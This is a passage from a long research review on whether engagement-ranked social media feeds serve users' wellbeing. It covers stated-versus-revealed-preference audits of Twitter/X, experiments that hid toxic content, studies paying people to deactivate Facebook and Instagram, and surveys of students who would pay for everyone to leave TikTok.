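Anwar and colleagues also propose a method for choosing what to recommend. In their model, each option gives the user some enrichment, which is what she really wants, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. She can also ignore the platform and do something else, so recommending the most enriching item may achieve nothing.

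The scores below are invented, for a user who gives temptation three times as much weight as enrichment and would otherwise gamble online.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | **8** | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | **8** | **6.5** |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, she gambles. If it recommends the science show, she watches it and gets an enrichment of 6. If it also recommends cat videos, she watches those instead and gets 2, so the extra option leaves her worse off. For a student who should be revising, the best recommendation could be something dull enough that she goes back to work.

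In simulations, this method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks or by ratings. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, and even the test with real film ratings relied on simulated choices. The method also requires the platform to know how worthwhile its users' other activities are, which is hard to learn without asking intrusive questions.

### Users who steer and platforms that exploit

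Users may also try to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. The algorithm maximises listening time, so it recommends the singer. Her reflective self can refuse the singer's songs until the algorithm stops recommending them, but each refusal means going without music that would have been of some benefit to her.

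Shirali shows that when other listeners' habits favour the singer strongly enough, refusing the singer's songs is worthwhile only if the listener looks far enough ahead. If a calm recommendation is worth b to her and one of the singer's songs is worth a, she must take into account more than b/(b − a) recommendations. Otherwise she gives in and the algorithm keeps serving the singer. The threshold is five when b = 5 and a = 4, but less than two when a = 2, so the hardest temptations to train away are those nearly as good as what she wants.

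A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as the calm ones, and the nuisance of pressing the button counts as 0.5. With b = 5 and a = 4, she would then need to look only three and a half recommendations ahead. Shirali assumes that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so steering is probably harder in practice than in the model.

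People do seem to choose strategically. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that users' choices depend partly on their beliefs about the algorithm and how far they look ahead. This gives platforms another reason to be careful with revealed preferences. A user who skips a video may dislike it, or may like it but not want the platform to recommend many more like it.

A platform could also use this kind of research against its users. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator of compulsive viewing, meant mainly to help reduce it. But the paper also suggests that companies could use the simulator to schedule videos that keep adults coming back without burning out. It identifies similarity between videos as a main cause of fatigue, so a company could vary the feed just before users tire of it. In the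 earlier example, such a company would be trying to hold p at 0.71.

All these models assume that what the user really wants stays the same while the platform learns about it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that it may change, because users' reactions train the algorithm that decides what they see next, and what they see may gradually change their values. A user's reflective judgement of the feed after five years would then be partly a product of the feed, so their approval would be weaker evidence that it had done them any good.

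## Twitter's ranking compared with what its users said they wanted

A platform that learns only from behaviour can, in theory, serve its users badly even when its operators mean well. Finding out whether a real platform does this requires asking its users, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did for Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

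### Two feeds for the same person

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts Twitter was about to show and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. They left out advertisements.

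In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm chose its ten posts by predicting ten kinds of reaction, such as reposting, replying or staying on a post for at least two minutes. The ten newest posts are what people would have seen without those predictions. Somebody who follows angry people will find angry posts in both feeds, so any difference between the feeds comes from the ranking. But the ranking can also influence which posts appear in the newest ten, because people often follow accounts that it has already shown them.

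Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed in random order. The feeds shared 2.35 posts on average, so each person saw about eighteen different posts. For each post, Milli and colleagues asked how its author seemed to feel, how it made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see posts like it on Twitter ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"). They asked further questions about posts the reader considered political. People could take part up to four times, and the final data came from 1,730 completed surveys.

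### Angrier, happier and barely more wanted

The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the newest posts, in standard deviations of users' average ratings. These averages vary much less than ratings of individual posts.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 | No clear difference |
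| Anxiety the reader felt | +0.12 | No clear difference |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | No clear difference |
| Whether the reader wanted posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Hostility towards the author's political opponents rose by 0.24 SD, appearing in about 11.6% of posts instead of 8.5%. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD).

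Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back. Readers felt happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. A hedonist would want to know whether the extra happiness made up for the rest, but the survey gives no way of weighing a little more happiness against a little more anger.

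Users said they wanted the posts in the engagement feed only slightly more than the newest posts. With "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as −1, both feeds averaged slightly over 0.5, so people mostly wanted what either feed gave them. They wanted the political posts in the engagement feed less than those among the newest posts, by about as much as if six or seven posts in every hundred had moved from "yes" to "indifferent". Since the engagement feed was still slightly ahead overall, it presumably did better with non-political posts.

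Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. That made it the better feed by revealed preference, but it was hardly better by stated preference, and worse on politics. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues would predict this if some of the extra time came from the impulsive self, although the audit didn't measure how long people stayed.

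The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%). They also had to consider posts they might normally have scrolled past. The results probably aren't explained by participants misreading the emotions of the people who wrote the posts, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they had the language model GPT-4 judge those emotions.

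Another limitation is that people gave their opinions straight after reading each post, and those opinions may have faded by the evening. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on partisan hostility over periods of up to three months. But *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting effect on political opinions. For seven weeks in 2023, the researchers randomly gave people either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their political opinions in a conservative direction.

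### A third feed, built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical third feed for each person, which ranked posts by stated preference. They scored each post 1, 0 or −1 by the person's answer, kept the ten highest-scoring posts and broke ties at random. The averages of about 0.5 imply that at least half of the answers were "yes", or at least nine out of eighteen posts for a typical person. Building this feed therefore mostly meant leaving out posts that people didn't want.

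The feed ranked by what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed, both in what the people posting expressed and in what readers felt. Some of that improvement was almost guaranteed, because each reader reported in the same sitting whether a post upset her and whether she wanted more like it, and people seldom ask for more of what upsets them. Nobody used this feed day to day, so the exercise doesn't show how people would feel after a month of it or whether they would keep opening the app.

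The third feed was also less partisan and less hostile, mostly because it dropped posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. Suppose a Democrat's engagement feed has two posts by Democrats insulting Republicans and two by Republicans insulting Democrats. If she says "yes" to the first pair and "no" to the second, her new feed contains half as much hostility, all of it aimed at Republicans. Readers' opinions of the two sides were no better after reading the third feed's posts than after reading the engagement feed's.

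On a theory that counts only present desires, nothing is wrong with this feed, because the Democrat doesn't want to read insults about people like her and no longer has to. Someone whose objective list includes knowledge might think she has lost something, because she will know less about what Republicans believe. Republicans may also be harmed if she thinks worse of them and votes or behaves accordingly. No theory of her wellbeing would count that harm, so a platform would need a second target to account for it.

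The survey question may be partly responsible, because users judged one post at a time. A person can turn down every post by her opponents and still dislike the idea of a one-sided feed, but she could say so only if somebody asked her about the feed as a whole.

The small pool also limited what people could ask for. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement. If all the Republican posts in the pool are rude, a Democrat who would welcome a polite one has no way to show it. A real platform could search far more posts and might find some she wanted.

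Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced the hostility towards opponents without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side. Ties were common enough that a second goal could make a large difference without overriding anybody's answers. But the researchers chose that goal without users having asked for it.

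Stated preferences don't always favour one's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed users more posts by people of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. This may be because people favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, but favour their own party even on reflection. If so, asking people to stop and think would correct only the first bias.

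### Values, replies and the difference between parties

Stated preferences can cover values as well as posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample would resemble the country. They asked about 19 values from a standard psychological theory, including tradition, caring and concern for nature.

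The researchers then collected two feeds from each person: the posts from accounts the person followed, and the "For You" feed that X's algorithm produced. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed by checking which posts from followed accounts reached it. They compared the resulting ranking of values with each person's own, using a correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

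The posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), with no difference between the parties. The posts that the algorithm amplified were slightly negatively related to people's values (−0.15). But users in both parties thought the algorithm amplified values that were positively related to their own.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
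| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a repeat of the study, the figure for amplification was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The evidence for a gap between the parties is therefore stronger than the evidence that the feed works against everybody's values.

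Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the gap. People like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to things they want to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a Democrat likes ten posts about protecting forests and writes one angry reply to a post about tradition. At those weights, the reply could count for more than all ten likes. The algorithm then shows her more posts about tradition, and when she argues with some of those, it shows her still more. Republicans may avoid this cycle because the posts they reply to are closer to their own values.

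Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that people engage more with content they disagree with. This overstates the result, because likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well and only replies did not. The evidence on replies is also limited, since the researchers had value labels for 961 reactions from 149 people and only about 65 of those (6.8%) were replies. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested the explanation experimentally.

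X may since have provided an informal test of how much predicting replies contributes to the spread of enraging posts. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told users that it had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to enrage them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and that this had cut enraging posts by an order of magnitude.

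A mismatch between a post's values and its reader's is weaker evidence than the answers in the Twitter audit. A woman who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are saying, and may be glad to have read a post whose values she rejects. Epstein himself worries about feeds that show people only their own values, which would repeat the problem with the third Twitter feed.

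### Wanting reliable news and clicking on something else

People may also say they want better information than they choose. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute with an imitation feed of eight posts and told them to react naturally. The high-quality posts came from sources such as reliable news outlets and fact-checkers, and the low-quality ones from sources such as conspiracy pages and extreme partisans. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed.

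The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts than to low-quality ones, but reacted to both about equally often. One participant had noticed the same conflict in real life, when liking a single conspiracy post led to many others they didn't want.

The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people who didn't have it. The condition for inclusion was also easy to meet, so the fact that 34 people passed and only four were excluded for failing it doesn't show that almost everybody has the gap. A person had to react to a low-quality post and later give that type no more than one coin. Dividing ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each only 1.25, so somebody with no strong views about quality could easily have qualified.

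In interviews, the same 20 people arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed sorted by total engagement did, and considered their own version more satisfying. Their feeds also mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed, unlike the third feed in the Twitter audit. However, they were choosing for somebody else while a researcher watched, from posts that the researchers had balanced politically. People may well choose more high-mindedly in that position than they would for their own feeds.

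### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed real feeds to learn what happens when people see less of what they say they dislike. The researchers recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements. A browser extension recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group. An algorithm scored each post or comment by the share of readers likely to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually before users could notice.

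It removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies, and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index that included time spent, reactions and advertisements seen. People spent 1.3 minutes (9%) less a day on Facebook and 1.8 minutes more a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

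The loss of engagement may not occur on every platform. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Making offensive content less visible had no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they read or what they posted.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that somebody may hate coming across a nasty post and still be unable to resist reading the comments. If so, the fall in engagement doesn't show that hiding toxic posts made people worse off, although an economist relying on revealed preference would conclude that it did. To test their explanation, they showed posts to another 4,120 people and varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing.

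The researchers also estimated welfare using willingness to accept, which here means the smallest payment for which a person would read more posts of the same kind. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, although the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no significant difference to the payment they wanted. People found the hateful post less entertaining than its neutral counterpart, and the post with swearing more entertaining. A filter that treats both hate and swearing as toxic therefore removes some posts that people seem to want to avoid and others that they enjoy.

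### Opinions about posts and symptoms of depression

None of the studies so far measured wellbeing, except on theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants. Milli and colleagues measured how people felt about individual posts in the moment and whether they wanted to see them. Epstein and colleagues measured values and reactions, and Kim and colleagues measured reactions and opinions about posts. The "welfare" in the toxic-content experiment is a price that depends on how unpleasant people expect the reading to be, and people often mispredict their feelings. None of the four studies measured people's happiness over weeks or their satisfaction with their lives.

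A later experiment came closer, and its result was the opposite of what most people would expect. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) again used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments for six weeks, this time for a random share of 664 desktop users. The experiment had two rounds, one during the 2024 US election campaign and one outside it, and measured anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires.

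Hiding toxic content made symptoms worse by 0.15 SD and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. The researchers converted the symptoms into quality-adjusted life years and put the harm at about $158 per person. They suggest two possible reasons. People with filtered feeds felt lonelier, and they thought less well of their own morals compared with other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer strangers behaving badly.

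This is one experiment with a surprising result, and it measured symptoms of anxiety and depression, which are only part of wellbeing. It also didn't directly test a feed built from stated preferences, because the extension hid every post above a fixed score, including any that a particular user would have wanted. A feed that removed only the posts each person rejected might do better, but an opinion survey couldn't show that it would, because people can sincerely want hostile posts gone and still feel worse after six weeks without them.

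## Paying people to leave Facebook

Other researchers have paid people to give up a platform completely, rather than just hiding toxic posts. They then measured how people felt and asked how much money they would want to stay away. This lets them compare how much people value a platform with how it affects their mood.

### A better month, at a price of $86

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run in the autumn of 2018, before the US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users through ads on the site and asked each person the least they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The 61% who asked for less than $102 stayed in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose some of them to be paid to deactivate, and the rest kept using Facebook as usual.

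People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, less depressed and less anxious. The gains were small, about 25% to 40% of the usual improvement from therapy. They also knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, writes that leaving improved wellbeing on every dimension the researchers measured. This overstates the result, because only those four measures of how people felt clearly improved.

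After the four weeks, the researchers asked how much people would want to stay off Facebook for another month. Sunstein reports a median of about $86 among those who had left. The fall from $100 only roughly measures what they had learned, because the $100 median includes people who asked for more than $102 and so never took part.

Economists often measure the benefit of a free service by how much people would need to be paid to give it up. Sunstein multiplies $86, the median payment for a month without Facebook, by roughly 250 million American users to get $21.5 billion. This estimate is crude because the total depends on the average payment, not the median. Allcott and colleagues concluded that such methods may overstate the benefit, though they still thought it was enormous. A hedonist, judging by how the same people felt, would conclude that Facebook had made their month slightly worse.

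### Why ask to be paid for feeling better?

Sunstein wonders why people who had just had a better month without Facebook didn't ask for only $5, or nothing, to stay off it for another month. He offers four explanations and calls them all speculative.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. Someone who had asked for $100 the month before may have knocked off a few dollars without thinking much about it. This could explain why the price fell so little, but not why it was $100 to begin with. People's behaviour also suggests that they learned more than their prices indicate. Several weeks after the experiment, those who had left were using the Facebook app less than the others and were more likely to have deleted it from their phones.

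People may also have failed to notice that they felt better, or not connected it with leaving Facebook. This is plausible because the gain was so small. The researchers could detect it by comparing hundreds of people who left with hundreds who stayed, but each participant could judge only from their own month. A woman who was slightly more cheerful in October might have credited a quieter month at work. Failing to notice the benefit would keep her price from falling, but it doesn't explain why she wanted to be paid to leave in the first place.

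That reason could be conformity. Leaving makes people unusual if everyone they know stays, and some may accept feeling slightly worse to do what their friends do. They may also worry about missing invitations. If so, they should accept less money to leave when others leave too. Later researchers tested this with students.

Sunstein's remaining explanation is that Facebook provides things people care about but surveys of feeling don't measure, such as political knowledge and contact with relatives. This fits the finding by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues that people sometimes choose a job or a home they expect to make them less happy. It also fits the finding that people who left Facebook knew less about the news, which would count as a loss if knowledge is on an objective list of what makes a life go well. But people who left also became more satisfied with their lives, and a judgement about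 life as a whole should in principle include whatever a person values. So the explanation better accounts for why people would forgo a better mood to stay on Facebook than for why they would forgo greater life satisfaction.

Habit and weak self-control may also keep people on the site. Brookings (2026) describes a field experiment in which people who were paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments stopped. Others used an app to limit their screen time, and were willing to pay for it. The researchers attribute about a third of social media use to self-control problems that habit makes worse. Some people would therefore pay for a block, which partly answers Sunstein's question about why they wouldn't. But somebody who wants to spend half an hour on Facebook instead of two hours may pay for a limit and still demand $86 to give up the site altogether.

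These explanations can all be true of different people. Suppose one user organises a football team through Facebook and would lose touch with the players, while another scrolls out of boredom and hasn't noticed that it makes him gloomy. Both may ask for $86, so we can't tell them apart from the median price. The first may be right to ask for that much, but the second would probably be better off leaving even without being paid.

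### Paying to use a platform and being paid to stop

The price people put on Facebook also depends on how the researcher asks. In April 2018, Sunstein asked 215 Facebook users the most they would pay to use it for a month, and asked another 234 the least they would accept to stop using it for a month. The first group's median answer was $1, and 46% would pay nothing. The second group's median answer was $59.

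He then asked a nationally representative sample of Americans the same two questions about nine platforms. The table shows the answers from users of five of those platforms, in dollars per month.

| Platform | Would pay to use it (median) | Would pay to use it (average) | Would accept to stop (median) | Would accept to stop (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5 | 17.58 | 99 | 95.54 |
| LinkedIn | 8 | 25.71 | 99 | 97.80 |
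| Pinterest | 5 | 20.97 | 100 | 102.92 |
| WhatsApp | 10 | 34.90 | 100 | 101.16 |
| YouTube | 5 | 17.27 | 88 | 90.78 |

People usually want about twice as much to give up something they own, such as a coffee mug, as they would pay to get it, though standard economic theory predicts that the two amounts should be much the same. Economists call this the endowment effect. The median amount Facebook users wanted for giving it up, $99 a month, was about twenty times the median they would pay to use it, $5 a month. Across 250 million users, those figures come to $24.75 billion and $1.25 billion a month, so the estimated benefit depends mostly on which of the two amounts the researcher chose to ask about.

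Sunstein suggests that social media may be a "wasting time good", something people use but, on reflection, don't value much. This resembles the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self keeps watching after the reflective self has had enough. But Sunstein also doubts that the small amounts people offer to pay show how much they value the platforms. Someone who has always used Facebook for free may answer $0 to protest against the idea of a fee. Asking people what they would pay also reminds them of what else they could buy with the money, which they may not consider when naming a price for stopping.

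The high prices look unreliable too. The median is $100 for both Pinterest, where people collect pictures, and WhatsApp, where they talk to their families, and the averages are almost equal. It is hard to believe that users value Pinterest as much as WhatsApp. Many people may have picked a round number that sounded like a lot, particularly as nobody was going to pay them. The $100 in the Facebook experiment is better evidence because real payments followed, and people who asked for too much could not take part.

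### A larger experiment before the 2020 election

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger test. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the US who spent at least 15 minutes a day on their platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and offered the others $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks.

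The study therefore compares six weeks away with one week away. Allcott and colleagues designed it this way so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving social media. If only one group had left, its members might have guessed that the researchers expected them to feel better and answered accordingly. But any lasting benefit from the first week would appear in both groups, so the comparison would miss it.

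At the end, people said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Leaving Facebook for the extra five weeks improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Either gain would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. On the happiness question alone, the Facebook result is equivalent to about one person in twenty answering "often" instead of "sometimes".

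The Facebook result is also more secure than the Instagram one. The researchers had 61 main outcomes, most of them political. If leaving had no effect on any of them, about three would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance (61 × 0.05). To allow for this, researchers calculate a q-value, which estimates what share of results at least that strong would be false alarms. The q-value was 0.002 for Facebook and 0.139 for Instagram. The researchers had set a limit of 0.05 in advance, so only the improvement from leaving Facebook remained significant after the correction.

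Averages may hide larger effects on some people. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the Facebook gains came mainly from people aged 35 and over. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not correct them for multiple tests, so the results are better treated as leads for further research.

Phone records also showed that people who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but reduced their total time on apps by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram saved 20 minutes there and spent all of it on other apps. Participants in the 2020 study reported a larger shift to offline activities, but the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of how they spent their time.

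Fewer than 1% of those invited made it into the main sample, and all of them had been willing to leave for $25 a week. People who would have demanded $500 may get more out of Facebook, or may find it harder to stop using it. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the research agreement gave the independent academics the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Reviews and daily limits

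The seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared with their own had an average effect of 0.11 SD. Individual results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, and the largest came from a study of only 140 people. Allcott and colleagues' estimates are smaller but much more precise.

A review by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues seems to contradict even these small gains. They pooled 10 experiments with 4,674 participants and found that giving up social media had no significant effect on pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction. The breaks lasted from one day to almost a month, and their length made no difference. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that most of the experiments were small, the participants were mainly university students, and many secretly checked their accounts.

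The headline is stronger than the evidence supports. In a simple comparison of two equal groups totalling 4,674 people, a true effect of 0.06 SD would be statistically significant only about half the time. The review is good evidence that a short break doesn't greatly change most people's mood, but it can't rule out a gain as small as the one from leaving Facebook.

Asking people to cut down has worked no better. In four experiments with more than 870 young adults, due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*, some participants limited their social media use while others carried on as usual. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026), the usual limit was 30 minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers also tried having people interact only with those they knew offline, and cutting out the apps that participants thought most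 affected their mental health. In the fourth experiment, they relaxed the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders.

None of these limits clearly improved wellbeing, but most participants didn't keep to them. Even those who did cut back improved no more than people using social media as usual, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. The experiments are a fair test of asking unmotivated young people to use social media less, but too few participants cut back for them to be a good test of the effect of using it less.

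People who are already struggling may benefit more. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes an experiment that 219 distressed people completed. Those with a limit of one hour a day halved their use, cutting it by 78 minutes on average, and became less lonely. This group differed from the young adults in both how distressed they were and how well they kept to the limit, so it isn't clear which explains the better result.

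Most of this research comes from the US and Western Europe. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader experiment. The researchers expect more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks, and will measure wellbeing, knowledge of the news, exposure to online hostility and attitudes to other groups. *Nature* has agreed in principle to publish the study whatever it finds, which removes the temptation to report only striking results. The team scheduled data collection throughout 2026. They have withheld the results of pilot experiments with 894 people in three countries so that academics and members of the public can predict the outcome first.

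### The dispute over adolescents

The Facebook and Instagram experiments enrolled only adults, but the fiercest argument is about teenagers. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) includes chapters from both sides. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that social media harms enough adolescents to have contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness in many Western countries. They cite surveys, company documents and experiments, and point to direct harms such as cyberbullying as well as to depression. Kiara Lloyd-Hurwitz and Andrew Przybylski urge more caution. They compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that fewer than 1% of the sources overlapped, and that the reports differed in how accurately they cited research and how strongly they stated their conclusions. The editors conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation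 for young people's falling wellbeing in some countries, but not all of it. In Western Europe, 15-year-old girls who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a full point lower, out of 10, than those who use it for less than an hour. But unhappy girls may also turn to social media more. When Allcott and colleagues made similar comparisons among their adult participants, the results sometimes pointed in the opposite direction from those of the experiment.

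### Leaving a platform doesn't test its ranking

People who leave Facebook lose the ranking algorithm along with their friends' photographs, local groups, birthday reminders and advertisements. Any of these losses could be responsible for the change in mood, and some may have opposite effects, so the results do not establish that ranking posts by engagement makes people unhappy.

Suppose people's average mood is 6.0 out of 10 when they use Facebook and 6.1 when they leave. The invented numbers below show two ways this could happen.

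| Situation | Mood if engagement ranking does harm | Mood if engagement ranking helps |
|---|---|---|
| Away from Facebook | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| On Facebook, ranked for engagement | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| On Facebook, newest posts first | **6.2** | **5.8** |

A deactivation experiment compares only the first two rows, which are the same in both columns. If the harm comes from the ranking, changing it would make using Facebook better than leaving. If the ranking helps, Facebook would be worse without it, perhaps because people would have to scroll past more dull posts to find news of their friends. To find out which is true, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change how it chooses posts, as the experiment with X's chronological feed did.

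People who left Facebook or Instagram spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other services, many of which also try to hold their users' attention. The experiments therefore measure the effect of leaving one platform and using others more, not the effect of giving up engagement-ranked feeds altogether.

Giving up a product can also affect people's lives when it has no social feed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had mainly used ChatGPT for tasks rather than company. Two weeks away reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD but did not significantly change emotional state. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from the assistant. A product can therefore leave people lonelier by replacing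 a reason to talk to somebody, whatever its designers optimised it for.

We also can't learn much from these experiments about what would happen if a platform disappeared. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that they usually remove one person from social media while her friends stay on it. A teenager who quits alone may miss the conversations her classmates are having online, but if they all quit, they might have those conversations at lunch.

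## Students who use TikTok and Instagram but would prefer that nobody did

A student may use TikTok mainly because everyone she knows does, so the amount she would need to be paid to quit while her friends stay doesn't show whether she is glad that TikTok exists. To find out, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, and how they would value it if all participants at their university left together.

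### Three questions about leaving

The researchers ran the TikTok survey in July 2023 and the Instagram survey in the following two months. Their final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. After practising with questions about Uber, each user answered three sets of questions about giving up the platform for four weeks.

In the first set, a student chose between keeping her account and deactivating it for a sum of money while everyone else carried on as usual. The offer rose each time she refused and fell each time she accepted, until the researchers knew her price to within $20. They told her that they would pick one student at each university, for whom a computer would draw a random offer. If the offer was above that student's price, she would deactivate her account and receive the full offer.

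This gives her a reason to answer honestly. Suppose her true price is $50. If she claims it is $90 and the computer offers $70, she misses a deal that would have left her $20 better off. If she claims it is $30 and the computer offers $40, she leaves for $10 less than staying is worth to her.

The second set repeated the choice, except that the researchers would also ask all the other participants at her university to deactivate for money. They told her that they would do this only if they recruited more than two thirds of the university's students, and that they expected 90% to comply.

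In the third set, one randomly chosen student would decide whether all the participants, including herself, left the platform. The others would receive just enough money to compensate them, so she didn't need to worry about their losses. She first chose without being offered any money. If she wanted everyone to leave, the researchers offered her money to keep everyone on. By turning down $40, she was in effect paying $40 to have everyone leave. If she wanted everyone to stay, they offered her money to change her mind. If she went back to the platform early, the deactivation would end for everybody, so she couldn't keep using it while the others were off it.

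The researchers asked 272 other students the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. The table shows the average payment users wanted in each case. A minus sign means they would pay.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| The student, after the others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| All participants at the university | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

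60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of an earlier version of the paper gives slightly larger effects. Students wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves and $47 to leave Instagram, but would pay $28 and $10 for everyone to leave. The shares willing to pay were 64% for TikTok and 48% for Instagram. News articles still quote some of these older figures.

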